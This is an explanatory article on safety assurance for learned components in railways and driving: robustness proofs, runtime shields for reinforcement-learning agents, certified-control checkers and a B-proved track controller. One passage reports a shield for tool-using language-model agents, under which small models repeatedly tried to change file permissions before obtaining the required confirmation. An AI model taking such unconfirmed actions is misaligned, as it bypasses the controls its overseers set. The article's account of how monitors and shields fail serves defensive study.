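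Rounding causes another difficulty. Many solvers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round their results when they run a network. Very close to the boundary between two answers, rounding can change which one the network gives. The 2026 organisers specified the software and its version so that these borderline cases would at least give the same result each time.

Robustness also covers much less than correctness. It concerns only images close to one chosen image, and someone still has to supply the right answer for that image. If the camera moves and shifts the scene by a single pixel, pixels along a sharp edge can change from black to white, which is far more than a small ε allows, so the proof no longer applies. Making ε larger doesn't solve this. A distant person may differ only slightly in brightness from the background, so a large enough ε puts an image with the person and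 one without in the same range. A robust network would then give both images the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them.

Proofs can establish more when a network's inputs have a clear meaning. ACAS Xu, one of the competition's benchmarks, consists of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Their inputs are quantities such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, not pixels. Engineers can specify that the network must not advise "no action needed" when another aircraft is close ahead, and a solver can check this for every distance and speed in a given range. These networks are also learned, so learning alone does not rule out a specification.

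### Two sensors and the fog

Many engineers would reply that no single network has to reach 10⁻⁹. If a train has two separate detection systems and brakes when either one reports an obstacle, it is only in danger when both miss it. If each system misses one obstacle in 31,600 and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle about once in a billion encounters. With three such systems, each could miss one in 1,000 for the same combined rate. About 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would be enough to support that rate for each system with 95% confidence. Adding systems also causes more unnecessary stops, because a false alarm from any of them stops the train.

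Leuschel and colleagues describe a project, HiDyVe, that used this approach, with several AI systems performing the same task. Its calculation puts the combined error probability below the standard's limit, provided the systems' errors are statistically independent.

Without independence, the probability that both systems A and B miss an obstacle is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

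The second factor can be much larger than B's ordinary miss rate. If 1% of A's misses have a cause that also makes B miss, such as thick fog, the two systems above will both miss about one obstacle in 3 million. That is over 300 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Improving B in clear weather would hardly reduce it.

Using different types of sensor can remove some shared causes of failure. Darkness affects a camera but not a lidar, which measures distances with its own laser light, though heavy snow can disturb both. Two networks that use different sensors may also share a weakness if their training data come from the same journeys and neither set includes, say, a person lying on the track.

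Engineers can look for such causes and test the systems together under each one, but this only covers the causes they have thought of. To confirm the combined rate directly, without assuming independence, they would again need about 3 billion encounters without a joint miss.

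## Can a formal model block a learned agent's unsafe actions?

Engineers can often write down what a vehicle must not do, such as accelerate when the car in front is less than 40 metres away, even though nobody can write down which images show an obstacle. A formal model can therefore restrict a learned component's choices even when the component itself is unproved. Most experiments with this idea use reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions earn the most reward in the long run.

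An agent trained to maximize reward can be dangerous even when training works well. If the reward for speed is high enough, driving fast and occasionally crashing can earn more total reward than driving safely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by adding a shield that enforces rules written in temporal logic while the agent learns and acts.

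### One decision on the motorway

Vu built a shield in B for a simulated three-lane motorway, in a 2024 study with Dunkelau and Leuschel called *Validation of Reinforcement Learning Agents and Safety Shields with ProB*. Once a second, the agent chooses one of five actions: FASTER, SLOWER, IDLE (keep the current speed), LANE_LEFT or LANE_RIGHT. Each action is an operation in the B model, and its guard says when the action counts as safe. This is the guard of FASTER, slightly rearranged:

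```
¬∃v.( v ∈ PresentVehicles − {EgoVehicle} ∧
      VehiclesX(v) > 0     ∧  VehiclesX(v) < 45 ∧
      VehiclesY(v) > −3.5  ∧  VehiclesY(v) < 3.5 )
```

EgoVehicle is the agent's own car. The other cars' positions are in metres from its centre, with X pointing forwards and Y sideways. The guard is true if no other car is in the box directly ahead. Cars are 5 metres long, so 45 metres between centres leaves a 40-metre gap.

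Suppose the agent's car is in the middle lane, 25 metres behind another car. In the left lane a car is 5 metres behind, and the right lane is empty. The agent's neural network estimates the long-term reward of each action (the numbers here are invented), and ProB evaluates the guards:

| Action | Estimated reward | Relevant part of the guard | Enabled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTER | 8.2 | Gap ahead of at least 40 m | No |
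| LANE_LEFT | 7.9 | No car on the left within 10 m ahead or behind | No |
| IDLE | 7.6 | Gap ahead of at least 30 m | No |
| LANE_RIGHT | 7.1 | No car on the right within 10 m ahead or behind | Yes |
| SLOWER | 6.0 | Gap of at least 10 m, or no safe lane change | Yes |

Without the shield, the agent would accelerate towards the car in front. The shield limits the agent to the last two actions, and the agent takes LANE_RIGHT because it has the higher estimate.

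The agent and ProB exchange this information through the SimB interface described earlier. After each action, ProB also checks the new state against the action's effect in the model. After FASTER, for instance, the car must not have slowed by more than 0.05 m/s unless it has crashed. This check can reveal errors in the simulator or the connection to it.

### Fewer crashes, but still more than one an hour

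Vu trained two agents, each for about 15 minutes. The default agent lost one point for a collision and gained up to half a point a second for speed. It crashed in more than half of its runs, so the second agent received twice the penalty for a collision and twice the reward for keeping to the right-hand lane. Neither had a shield during training. SimB then ran each agent 1,000 times with the shield and 1,000 times without it, for up to 60 seconds per run:

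| | Default, no shield | Default, shield | Higher penalty, no shield | Higher penalty, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a crash | 45.4% | 91.8% | 78.5% | 97.4% |
| Runs that always kept the safety distances | 6.4% | 49.2% | 41.6% | 70.5% |
| Average speed (m/s) | 23.4 | 21.5 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| Average distance (m) | 876 | 1,213 | 1,117 | 1,238 |

Vu checked safety distances of 10 metres lengthways and 2 metres sideways, along with speed limits and limits on braking and acceleration. The shielded agents drove more slowly but got further, because a crash ends the run.

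Even the best combination crashed 26 times in about 16 hours of simulated driving. Vu replayed the crashes in ProB and found that almost all had the same cause. The agent's lowest speed setting was 20 m/s, so choosing SLOWER at that speed had no effect, and the car ran into slower traffic. In one rare case, the agent's car and another car moved into the middle lane from opposite sides at the same moment. The guards had checked only the cars' positions before the move.

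The thesis also contains a follow-up. Leuschel replaced the fixed distances with a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving. The required gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes the worst: the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate c, while the rear car accelerates at rate a until its driver responds and then brakes at rate b. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the response time is one second, and all three rates are 5 m/s². The rear car covers 22.5 metres before it starts to brake and another 62.5 while braking, and the front car stops within 40, so the gap must be 45 metres. If the rear car is doing 30 m/s, it must be 115 metres, nearly three times what the first shield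 required for FASTER.

Vu trained new agents that could slow down to a standstill. They were much safer to begin with, so he also trained an adversarial agent, which earned rewards for crashing. These are the shares of runs without a crash, again out of 1,000:

| Agent | No shield | Fixed distances | RSS distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Higher penalty | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
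| Adversarial | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

The adversarial agent is the most informative because it keeps testing the shield, which a careful agent rarely needs. For the other two agents, 1,000 runs without a crash show only that the chance of a crash is below about 0.3% per minute of driving, by the 3/n rule. Vu calls the RSS shield preliminary and gives no complete proof of it.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

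If the software works as intended, a shield guarantees that the agent never takes an action whose guard is false in the state that ProB received. Proving that the shield also prevents crashes requires an invariant that rules out a crash. Every enabled action must preserve this invariant, whatever the other cars do, and at least one action must always be enabled. "No crash so far" is too weak an invariant, because it holds even for a car travelling at 30 m/s one metre behind a stationary lorry.

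The 2024 model could not support such a proof. Its FASTER operation allows the variable Crash to become TRUE or FALSE after any step, however large the gap. This lets ProB accept whatever the simulator returns, but nothing about collisions can be proved from the guards.

Even a proved shield works only if its model matches the world. ECOOP (2026), a programming conference, described an accurate model of the environment as the central assumption of shielding in its announcement of a lecture on the subject. This assumption can fail in the motorway task, which the Düsseldorf group turned into a public challenge for the ABZ 2025 conference after the 2024 study. Several teams built shields for it. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found that the simulator's "brake" action could make a car accelerate. The action reduces the car's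 target speed by 5 m/s, and a controller then brings the car to that target. A car doing 10 m/s on its way up to 20 m/s therefore speeds up to 15 m/s when the agent brakes. If a shield allowed only braking in an emergency, this car would still accelerate and the emergency would get worse.

The shield also needs to receive the true state. In these experiments it gets the other cars' positions from the simulator, not from a camera, and it can still miss a car. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, tests a shield written in another formal language, Asmeta, on the same motorway. There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the shield and one in 800 runs with it. The agent could observe only the four nearest cars ahead. Before the crash, all four were in other lanes, so the car directly ahead did not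 appear in the data until it was too late.

Bombarda and colleagues then let the agent and shield act twice a second instead of once, and saw no crash in 100 runs of the same kind. This is weak evidence that the change solved the problem, because they had seen only one crash in 50 runs before it. If the true crash rate were still 2%, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 runs.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies shields for agents that see only part of their surroundings. A cautious shield can restrict the agent to actions that are safe in every state compatible with its observations. Such a shield can still allow an unsafe action if an observation is false, as when a train's camera reports "track free" at a stop sign.

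Finally, at least one safe action has to remain. Vu points out that when other cars surround the agent's car, there may be no action that guarantees the safety distance. The RSS shield then normally falls back on SLOWER. ProB's deadlock search could confirm that some action is always enabled, but not that this action is safe. In the 2024 study, SLOWER was enabled just before most of the crashes.

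A shield has to look far enough ahead to avoid such dead ends. In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) model-check the agent's actions in ranked order until one passes. An action passes if the car stays at least two seconds from a collision until the next check. Looking only that far ahead keeps the search short enough to run while driving, but does not by itself rule out an action that passes now and leaves no safe choice a few steps later.

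### Proving a shield and measuring it

Bombarda and colleagues verified their shield before running it. A model checker confirmed, for example, that whenever the gap is at most the RSS distance, the next action is SLOWER. This shows that the shield follows its rule, but not that the rule prevents collisions, because the property doesn't describe how cars move.

Prebet and colleagues proved that part for two cars in a single lane, using KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. In their model, the other car can accelerate or brake at any moment within its physical limits. The agent's car has a guaranteed minimum braking power and reacts within a fixed time. The proof shows that, under these assumptions, the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts, provided a crash was avoidable at the start. They used the proof to derive a formula for checking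 each action as the car drives.

The researchers tested the shield on an agent trained in the simulator's ordinary traffic, where the car in front rarely brakes hard. When they made that car brake hard, the agent crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the shield and never crashed with it.

They then trained a second agent with frequent emergency braking, and it drove 1,000 simulated test runs without a shield and without a crash. A solver that searched the network's whole range of inputs still found 11,059 regions where the agent could choose an action that the formula forbids. Prebet and colleagues started the simulator from one point in each region, which produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked hard.

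The two results are compatible. The test runs started from randomly chosen situations, which rarely fell into the dangerous regions, while the solver searched specifically for those regions. The simulation estimate holds only for the mix of situations in the test runs.

Simulation can still expose errors in the model behind a proof. In 221 of the crashes above, the car would have crashed even if it had braked as hard as possible, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator caused this discrepancy by calculating motion in short time steps. With shorter steps, braking as hard as possible prevented these crashes, although the agent's own choice still led to a crash in almost all cases. The model was right here, but Prebet and colleagues note that it could just as well have been wrong.

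### The price of caution

A shield also has to let the car make progress, so Bombarda and colleagues measured how far the car travelled with three single-lane versions. The strictest version always assumes that the agent's car is at top speed and the car in front is stationary. With the rates used above and a top speed of 40 m/s, it would require a gap of 245 metres. The agent detects other cars only up to 200 metres away, so the shield would brake whenever any car was in range.

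These are the average distances that the default agent covered in 100 seconds, with one decision a second:

| Shield | Distance | Crashes in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | 0 |
| Brake if the gap is below the worst-case distance | 0.08 km | 0 |
| Brake if the gap is below the RSS distance | 0.89 km | 0 |
| As above, and accelerate if the gap is large | 1.44 km | 0 |

This agent had no crashes without a shield, so the strict shield prevented none, but it cut the distance driven by more than 90%. It did so while overriding only 15% of the agent's decisions. Once the car had fallen far enough behind the traffic, the shield switched off, and the agent, with no car in view, slowed to a stop by itself. The last version drove further than the unshielded agent because it also corrected this fault, but hand-written rules made 40% of its decisions.

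How a shield responds after blocking an action also matters. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a shield, not written in B, for language models that read, change, delete and send files. When it blocks an action, it prompts the model to choose again. One small model tended to change file permissions before getting the required confirmation. After the shield blocked this, the model went back to get the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. Stopping the task at the first forbidden action would have been just as safe but would have prevented this recovery. In one setting, an even smaller model always began with the forbidden step, halted safely every time and never completed the task.

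## Can a simple program check a network's sign detections?

Certified control is meant to catch errors that a shield with a map of the signals cannot recognise, such as a report of "track free" at a stop sign. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposed this architecture for self-driving cars.

### Evidence instead of a second opinion

Engineers often guard a complex controller with a monitor, a simpler program that blocks dangerous actions. The monitor needs information about the vehicle's surroundings, so it usually either relies on the main perception system or has its own. Jackson and colleagues rejected the second option, arguing that a monitor with its own perception cannot at once be small enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions.

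Their example is a car with a lidar in falling snow, where some laser pulses bounce off snowflakes close to the car. If the monitor ignores close reflections until they make up 10% of the total, it can miss a motorcycle, which may produce a smaller share. If it reacts to a smaller share, it may brake for snow on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would solve the problem, but it would make the monitor hard to verify.

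In certified control, the main controller does this work instead of the monitor, and it may use neural networks or any other method. The controller selects sensor readings that show its proposed action to be safe. The monitor checks only those readings, which is often much easier than finding them.

In the snow example, the controller removes the points it classifies as snowflakes and submits the rest. The monitor checks that every remaining point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the whole lane, and that no gap between them exceeds a fixed limit. If the limit is 20 cm in both directions, an obstacle 25 cm wide and 25 cm high cannot fit in a gap, so at least one submitted point must lie on it, and that point would be too close. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and removes its points, it leaves a large gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.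 A tall, thin pole could still fit between the points.

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162, including libraries.

### Two semicircles at an angle

The Düsseldorf group adapted the idea to cameras. Leuschel and colleagues write in the final report on KI-LOK that they chose shunting signs because their shapes are simpler than those of obstacles in general. Roßbach and Leuschel wrote a checker for Sh0, Sh1 and Wn7, the three signs that differ only in the angle of their two semicircles.

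Given a certificate (image, sign name and box), the checker works as follows:

1. Cut out the box, scale it to 206 by 206 pixels and convert it to shades of grey.
2. Trace the contours, which are the outlines of shapes, with OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library.
3. Discard contours that are too small or too large.
4. Calculate the area of each remaining contour, and fit a straight line through it to find its angle to the horizontal.
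5. Look for two contours that together satisfy the definition of the reported sign.

With the tolerances in the prototype, the definition has these conditions:

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Size | Each contour covers 10% to 30% of the cut-out picture |
| Similar area | The second area is within 20% of the first |
| Similar angle | The second angle is within 20% of the first |
| No overlap | The contours have no points in common |
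| Orientation | Both angles are within 18° of the expected one: 0° for Sh0, 45° for Sh1, 90° for Wn7 |

The size condition here is an interpretation, because the published formula compares a contour's area with the picture's height and width, which would allow only tiny contours of 21 to 62 square pixels.

Suppose the camera sees a stop sign (Sh0), slightly tilted. The checker finds two contours with areas of 8,000 and 8,800 square pixels, at angles of 10° and 11°. The table shows what happens if the network names the sign correctly and what happens if it reports Sh1:

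| Check | Reported as Sh0 | Reported as Sh1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both areas between 4,244 and 12,731 | Pass | Pass |
| 8,800 between 6,400 and 9,600 | Pass | Pass |
| 11° between 8° and 12° | Pass | Pass |
| No points in common | Pass | Pass |
| Within 18° of the expected angle | Pass (10° and 11° away) | Fail (35° and 34° away) |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

The rejected report is the worst case in the yard. The permitted angles are 0° to 18° for Sh0, 27° to 63° for Sh1 and 72° to 108° for Wn7. These ranges do not overlap, so the same two contours cannot pass as two different signs.

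The condition on similar angles is stricter for small angles because its tolerance is a percentage. If the two halves of a real stop sign measure 2° and 3°, the second angle would have to be between 1.6° and 2.4°, and the checker would reject the sign over a difference of one degree. At 45° the same rule allows a difference of 9°. A fixed tolerance in degrees would avoid this.

### Two wrong acceptances in 30,619

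No suitable public images of these signs existed, so Roßbach and Leuschel generated their test images. They took a small number of pictures of the signs, then blurred or mirrored them, changed their brightness, or added noise. They pasted one to four of these pictures onto each frame from videos filmed in train cabs, which produced the 45,472 images mentioned earlier, containing 74,935 signs.

They ran three sizes of YOLOv8, a widely used object-detection network, on these images and passed every detection to the checker:

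| Network | Parameters | False positives before → after | True positives before → after | True positives rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 3.2 million | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 18.9% |
| Small | 11.2 million | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 18.8% |
| Medium | 25.9 million | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 9.1% |

The checker let through only 2 of 30,619 false positives. It took about 0.7 milliseconds per certificate, less than the 2 to 8 milliseconds the networks needed. In an earlier test in 2023, Roßbach and Leuschel used different background images, and the checker let through 5 of 14,086 false positives.

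The number of independent trials is far smaller than these counts, since all the signs came from a few pictures and the three networks saw the same images. The scoring was also rough. Roßbach and Leuschel judged whether a detection was correct by comparing it with the nearest labelled sign, and they mention no limit on the distance. If a network took a bush for an Sh0 and the nearest labelled sign was an Sh0, the detection would count as correct. The checker would probably reject the bush, and the table would then show that rejection as a lost true positive.

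The rejections are still a serious drawback. The checker rejected almost one in five correct detections from the two smaller networks, and each one became a false negative, which can be dangerous if the sign is an Sh0. The published totals combine the three signs, so it is unclear how many of the 20,675 rejected detections were stop signs. When Gruteser and colleagues ran the checker with the train model on images from real videos, it rejected every false detection but also more correct detections of stop signs than expected.

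Leuschel and colleagues report that the checker rejects correct detections when the sign is too small in the image or the box is too far off-centre. A sign that is too small at first might pass once the train is closer, but the test used single images, so it could not measure this.

Signs that the network fails to detect never reach the checker. The networks produced between 16,932 and 23,202 fewer detections than there were signs. Roßbach and Leuschel think this is probably because they trained the networks on real images, not generated ones.

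### Why the published recall looks better

Recall is the share of the signs present that the system finds and names correctly. Roßbach and Leuschel report that the checker lowered recall only slightly, for example from 0.71 to 0.66 for the nano network. However, 40,563 true positives out of 74,935 signs gives a recall of 0.54 rather than 0.71.

The published figure appears if the denominator contains only the true positives and the signs without any detection. The nano network made 58,003 detections, which leaves 74,935 − 58,003 = 16,932 signs, and

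40,563 / (40,563 + 16,932) = 0.71

The same calculation reproduces all six published recall figures. It leaves out every sign that the network detected but misnamed. After the check, it also leaves out every correct detection that the checker rejected, which is the very loss that recall should reveal. Dividing by all 74,935 signs gives a different picture:

| Network | Published recall before → after | Share of all signs before → after |
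|---|---|---|
| Nano | 71% → 66% | 54% → 44% |
| Small | 68% → 64% | 65% → 53% |
| Medium | 64% → 62% | 56% → 50% |

The miss rates of 29% to 36% given earlier for the networks alone come from the published figures. If misnamed signs also count as misses, the range is 35% to 46%.

The F-score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, also changes. Roßbach and Leuschel report a rise from 0.70 to 0.79 for the nano network. With all signs in the denominator, it stays at 0.61 after the check. The small network's score falls from 0.77 to 0.69, and the medium network's rises only from 0.66 to 0.67. These results weaken their case less than they might seem to, because they say the checker is meant to prevent hazards, not to improve average performance.

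The 2023 article did divide by all the signs, so its recall figures are not comparable with the later ones. On that basis, the nano network's recall after the check fell from 0.50 to 0.44, although the reported figures rise from 0.50 to 0.66. Leuschel and colleagues credit improvements to the algorithm with keeping the loss of recall to a minimum, but the published counts don't show such an improvement. The check lowered recall by 5 to 9 percentage points in 2023 and by 5 to 12 in 2025. The images were different, so this doesn't prove that the checker got worse.

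### What a proof would have to cover

Jackson and colleagues needed two proofs for their lidar monitor. The first, which they wrote by hand, shows that the code checks exactly what its specification requires. The second shows that a certificate that meets the specification rules out an obstacle of a certain size within the stopping distance. It uses a geometric argument about gaps, which they proved and also confirmed with Z3, an automatic solver, for rows of up to 100 points.

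For the sign checker, the first proof would show that the program accepts an image exactly when it meets the definition. Roßbach and Leuschel had not done this for their prototype, which is written in Python. They plan to rewrite it in a language with stricter types and verify that version. They expect the proof to be easy, because the program's own code mostly compares numbers. (Engineers can also develop a checker in B, as the next section shows.)

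But the numbers come from OpenCV, and Roßbach and Leuschel assume that its functions are correct. They call them "proven-in-use", meaning that many people have relied on them, though nobody has formally verified them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor is only valid if the representations it reads are correct. The library's documentation shows two places where this matters:

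- **Tracing contours.** According to OpenCV, the function works on a binary image, in which every pixel is either black or white. Roßbach and Leuschel describe only a conversion to grey. A proof would also need the rule that turns grey into black or white, because a different threshold can move the outlines.
- **Calculating areas.** An older page of the documentation, OpenCV's *structural analysis and shape descriptors*, notes that the calculated area can differ from the number of pixels inside the contour. It is also likely to be wrong if the contour crosses itself.

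Someone would have to verify these functions or replace them with simpler ones. Jackson and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem because their first monitor used Python's built-in sorting function. They changed the certificate so that the controller had to supply the points in order and the monitor didn't have to sort them. A similar change might work for signs, with the controller submitting the two contours and the checker confirming that they follow edges in the image.

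The second proof is a much bigger obstacle. It would have to show that every image that meets the definition really contains the reported sign. This is false, because one of the wrong detections that got through satisfied every condition. Roßbach and Leuschel note that lowering the orientation tolerance from 18° to below 8° would have excluded it, but stricter tolerances also reject more real signs.

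The overlap condition may leave another gap. As published, it only requires that the two contours share no points. The inner and outer edges of a rectangular frame share none, and if the frame is thin, their areas and angles are similar. If OpenCV returns both edges, a frame of the right size tilted at 45° would pass as an Sh1.

Better conditions could close gaps like these, but a camera image remains weaker evidence than a lidar reading. A laser pulse that returns from 50 metres away shows that nothing blocked its path up to that point. But a sign has its meaning only by convention, and other things can look like it. Jackson and colleagues had the same problem with their certificate for lane markings, which they call inherently less trustworthy than the lidar certificate. In one case they cite, a car apparently mistook sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane marking. They therefore designed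 another certificate that uses lidar points to show that the marking lies on the ground.

Even a correctly identified Sh1 does not prove that the locomotive may move. The sign may apply to a neighbouring track, and the 2023 article explicitly does not address which signals are relevant. The image may also be out of date. In one of Jackson and colleagues' experiments, the camera signed and timestamped each image, and the monitor rejected images more than 0.8 seconds old. The sign certificate has no signature or timestamp, so if the camera froze on an image of an Sh1, the checker would keep accepting the sign.

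Leuschel and colleagues see little promise in extending the method to other signs and objects.

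## Can a controller proved in B check a network's view of the track?

The sign checker had to judge signs by their appearance, which other objects can share. Track gives a checker firmer evidence because the two rails of a standard-gauge line are always 1,435 mm apart. CLEARSY and the International Union of Railways (UIC) built a proof of concept based on this fact. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes how a neural network proposes a path for the train and a controller developed with the B method checks it. According to CLEARSY, safety then depends on the controller alone.

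The work is part of a UIC project that started in late 2022 to find ways to show that new technologies are safe. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) credits the idea to MIT, where Jackson and colleagues had developed certified control.

### One network and two cameras

Henon presents the system as a sequence of steps:

1. The network receives an image from the first camera and marks the path of the track, if it finds one.
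2. The controller takes an image from the second camera and searches for edges along both sides of that path, where the rails should be.
3. It checks that the two lines could be parallel rails 1,435 mm apart, on a track no steeper and no more sharply curved than a railway can be.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the path and sends this to the train. If no path passes the checks, the distance is 0.

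The network is a U-Net, a common design for dividing an image into regions. In the certificates for signs and lidar, the evidence came from the main system's own sensors. Jackson and colleagues also considered a monitor with an additional sensor, which the main system would direct. The second camera works much like that sensor. Henon points out that the two views match only if both cameras work and point in the right direction.

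This comparison could still miss a frozen second camera. On a long straight the view hardly changes, so an old image would continue to match and would show clear rails even after an obstacle had appeared. If the network then drew its path through the obstacle, the controller would accept that path. Timestamps on the images, which Jackson and colleagues used for lane markings, would prevent this.

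### From pixels to metres

Henon bases the geometry on the pinhole camera, the simplest model of how a lens projects a scene. In this model, two rails at distance Z (in metres) appear

w = f × 1.435 / Z

pixels apart, where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000, which for an image 1,920 pixels wide means a wide-angle lens. The controller measures w and calculates Z = 1,435/w. The table shows how much an error of one pixel matters:

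| True distance | Separation of the rails | Result if measured 1 pixel too narrow | Result if measured 1 pixel too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 71.8 pixels | 20.3 m | 19.7 m |
| 100 m | 14.4 pixels | 107 m | 93 m |
| 500 m | 2.9 pixels | 767 m | 371 m |

As long as the rails are many pixels apart, the error is about Z²/1,435 metres per pixel, so doubling the distance quadruples it. Errors of this size are hard to avoid because the top of a rail is only about 7 cm wide, and beyond 70 m it spans less than one pixel.

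Henon reports poor accuracy at long range and attributes it to the lack of zoom. A lens with f = 5,000 would show the rails 14 pixels apart at 500 m, but it would cover only about 22° instead of 88°, so the track could leave the picture on a curve.

An overestimate is the dangerous kind of error. If the measurement is never wrong by more than one pixel, the controller can add a pixel before it divides:

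Z = 1,435 / (w + 1)

The result is then never too long, but often much too short. When the rails are visible for 500 m and the measurement is exact, the controller reports 371 m. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs 386 m to stop, so it would have to slow down on a clear track.

The separation at one point cannot show that two lines are rails, because any separation fits some distance. The limits on slope and curvature make the check demanding. Suppose the camera looks straight ahead from 2.5 m above the rails, and the network mistakes two lines that are not rails for a track. The lines are 30 pixels apart at a point 50 pixels below the horizon, and 28 pixels apart at a point 25 pixels below it. If they were rails, the first point would be 47.8 m away and 2.4 m below the camera, and the second would be 51.3 m away and 1.3 m below it. The track would have to climb 1.1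 m within 3.4 m, a slope of more than 30%, so the controller rejects the path.

### What B can prove about the distance

The main safety property in Henon's presentation is that the reported distance must always be shorter than the true free distance, so that the train stops before the first obstacle. (A controller that always reported 0 would satisfy this too.) Henon derives the property from four others. He does not say which of them B proves, so the right-hand column here is an assessment based on what B's proof obligations can express:

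| Property | Where the evidence can come from |
|---|---|
| A path that the controller accepts is really a free track | Tests and arguments about the physical world; in a B model this can only be an assumption |
| The formulas for the distance are correct | A geometric proof, which assumes a correct camera model and a limit on measurement errors |
| The code follows the formulas | Proof in B |
| The hardware runs the code correctly | Redundant processors and checks during operation |

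Henon keeps splitting such properties until each one is either guaranteed by the design or made a condition that others must meet, such as maintenance staff keeping the cameras aligned.

The calculation of the distance shows what a proof in B adds. The following operation is an illustration, not CLEARSY's code. It receives the measured separation ww in whole pixels and returns a distance in millimetres:

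```
dist ← free_distance(ww) =
  PRE ww ∈ 1..1920
  THEN dist :∈ {dd | dd ∈ ℕ ∧ dd × (ww + 1) ≤ 1435000} END
```

The specification allows any distance that is not too long. The implementation can be

dist := 1435000 / (ww + 1)

B's division of whole numbers rounds down here, so multiplying the result by ww + 1 never gives more than 1,435,000, and the proof succeeds. If the programmer rounds to the nearest millimetre instead, the result for 14 pixels is 95,667. Multiplying that by 15 gives 1,435,005, so the proof fails. The extra third of a millimetre is harmless, but the same obligation also fails if the programmer forgets to add the extra pixel, and that mistake could turn 500 m into 767 m.

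The proof takes the value of ww as given. Engineers can also specify edge detection, for example as finding places where the brightness changes by more than a fixed amount, and prove that the code does this, but that proof cannot show that a rail caused the change in brightness.

### The computer under the controller

Lecomte's controller runs on a "safety-grade computing platform". CLEARSY's safety computer, the one with four copies of the software, is such a platform. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes its two ordinary microcontrollers, small processors for which the standards assume a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. SIL 4 requires a rate a thousand times lower, so the platform must detect failures and react safely.

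The tools turn one proved B model into two different binary programs. CLEARSY's own compiler produces one directly, and the other is translated into C and compiled with GCC. Both microcontrollers run both programs. Each microcontroller compares the two programs' variables in every cycle, and the microcontrollers compare variables with each other at least every 50 milliseconds. If they find a difference, the board switches off its outputs and does nothing more until someone resets it. Each output needs power from one microcontroller and a command from the other, so a microcontroller that stops working can't leave a "track free" output switched on.

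The translators and compilers are unproved, so the safety case depends on two tools from independent teams not making the same error with the same effect. Once an analysis has ruled out shared causes, Lecomte and colleagues consider such a coincidence less likely than the atmosphere disappearing. The platform had passed certification three times by 2020.

Its processors run roughly 50 million instructions per second, which is slow for image processing. Ten full-HD images a second contain about 21 million pixels. Since each microcontroller runs two copies of the program, each copy could run only about one instruction per pixel, far too few to search an image for a track. Checking a proposed path takes much less work. If the controller examines 20 pixels around each of the two rails in 500 rows of the image, that is 20,000 pixels per image, and each copy can run about 125 instructions per pixel.

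This is a rough estimate for the 2020 hardware, whose starter boards had only on/off inputs and could not have received a camera image. A version with cameras would also have to give both microcontrollers exactly the same image, because the board shuts down if their inputs differ.

### What the prototype has shown

The U-Net was trained on 650 images from Microsoft's Train Simulator, each paired with the correct path. It reached the accuracy of about 90% mentioned earlier after ten passes through the set. Henon calls the training set rather small and unbalanced.

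Henon does not explain whether the 90% refers to pixels or to whole images. If it refers to pixels and the path fills a tenth of a typical picture, a network that never marked any track would also score 90%. For safety, this figure matters less than whether the controller works, because a working controller rejects a wrong path, perhaps causing an unnecessary stop. Henon's presentation omits the more important numbers, which are how many wrong paths the controller accepts and how many correct ones it rejects, so his conclusion that the method "works in this case" rests more on the design than on measurements.

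Tests on real track could now use a shared data set. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) presents the first benchmark suite for railway perception. The suite includes rail detection, with scenes from stations, cities and open country.

Real scenes will also include rails that are hard to see, for instance under snow. Jackson and colleagues' check for lane markings failed in this way when other cars hid the lines, and once when a line was too faded. Such a failure is safe for the train, but it makes the train stop.

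Lecomte describes the work as ongoing and leaves out the full certification process. Henon says the prototype is not a product and that a real system would combine different types of sensor.

### Visible rails on a blocked track

The whole argument depends on the first property in the table, that an accepted path is free. Henon justifies this by saying that "nothing else than an actual free track can look like" two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart in front of the train. The test of this claim below is an independent calculation based on the published design, not a result of the project.

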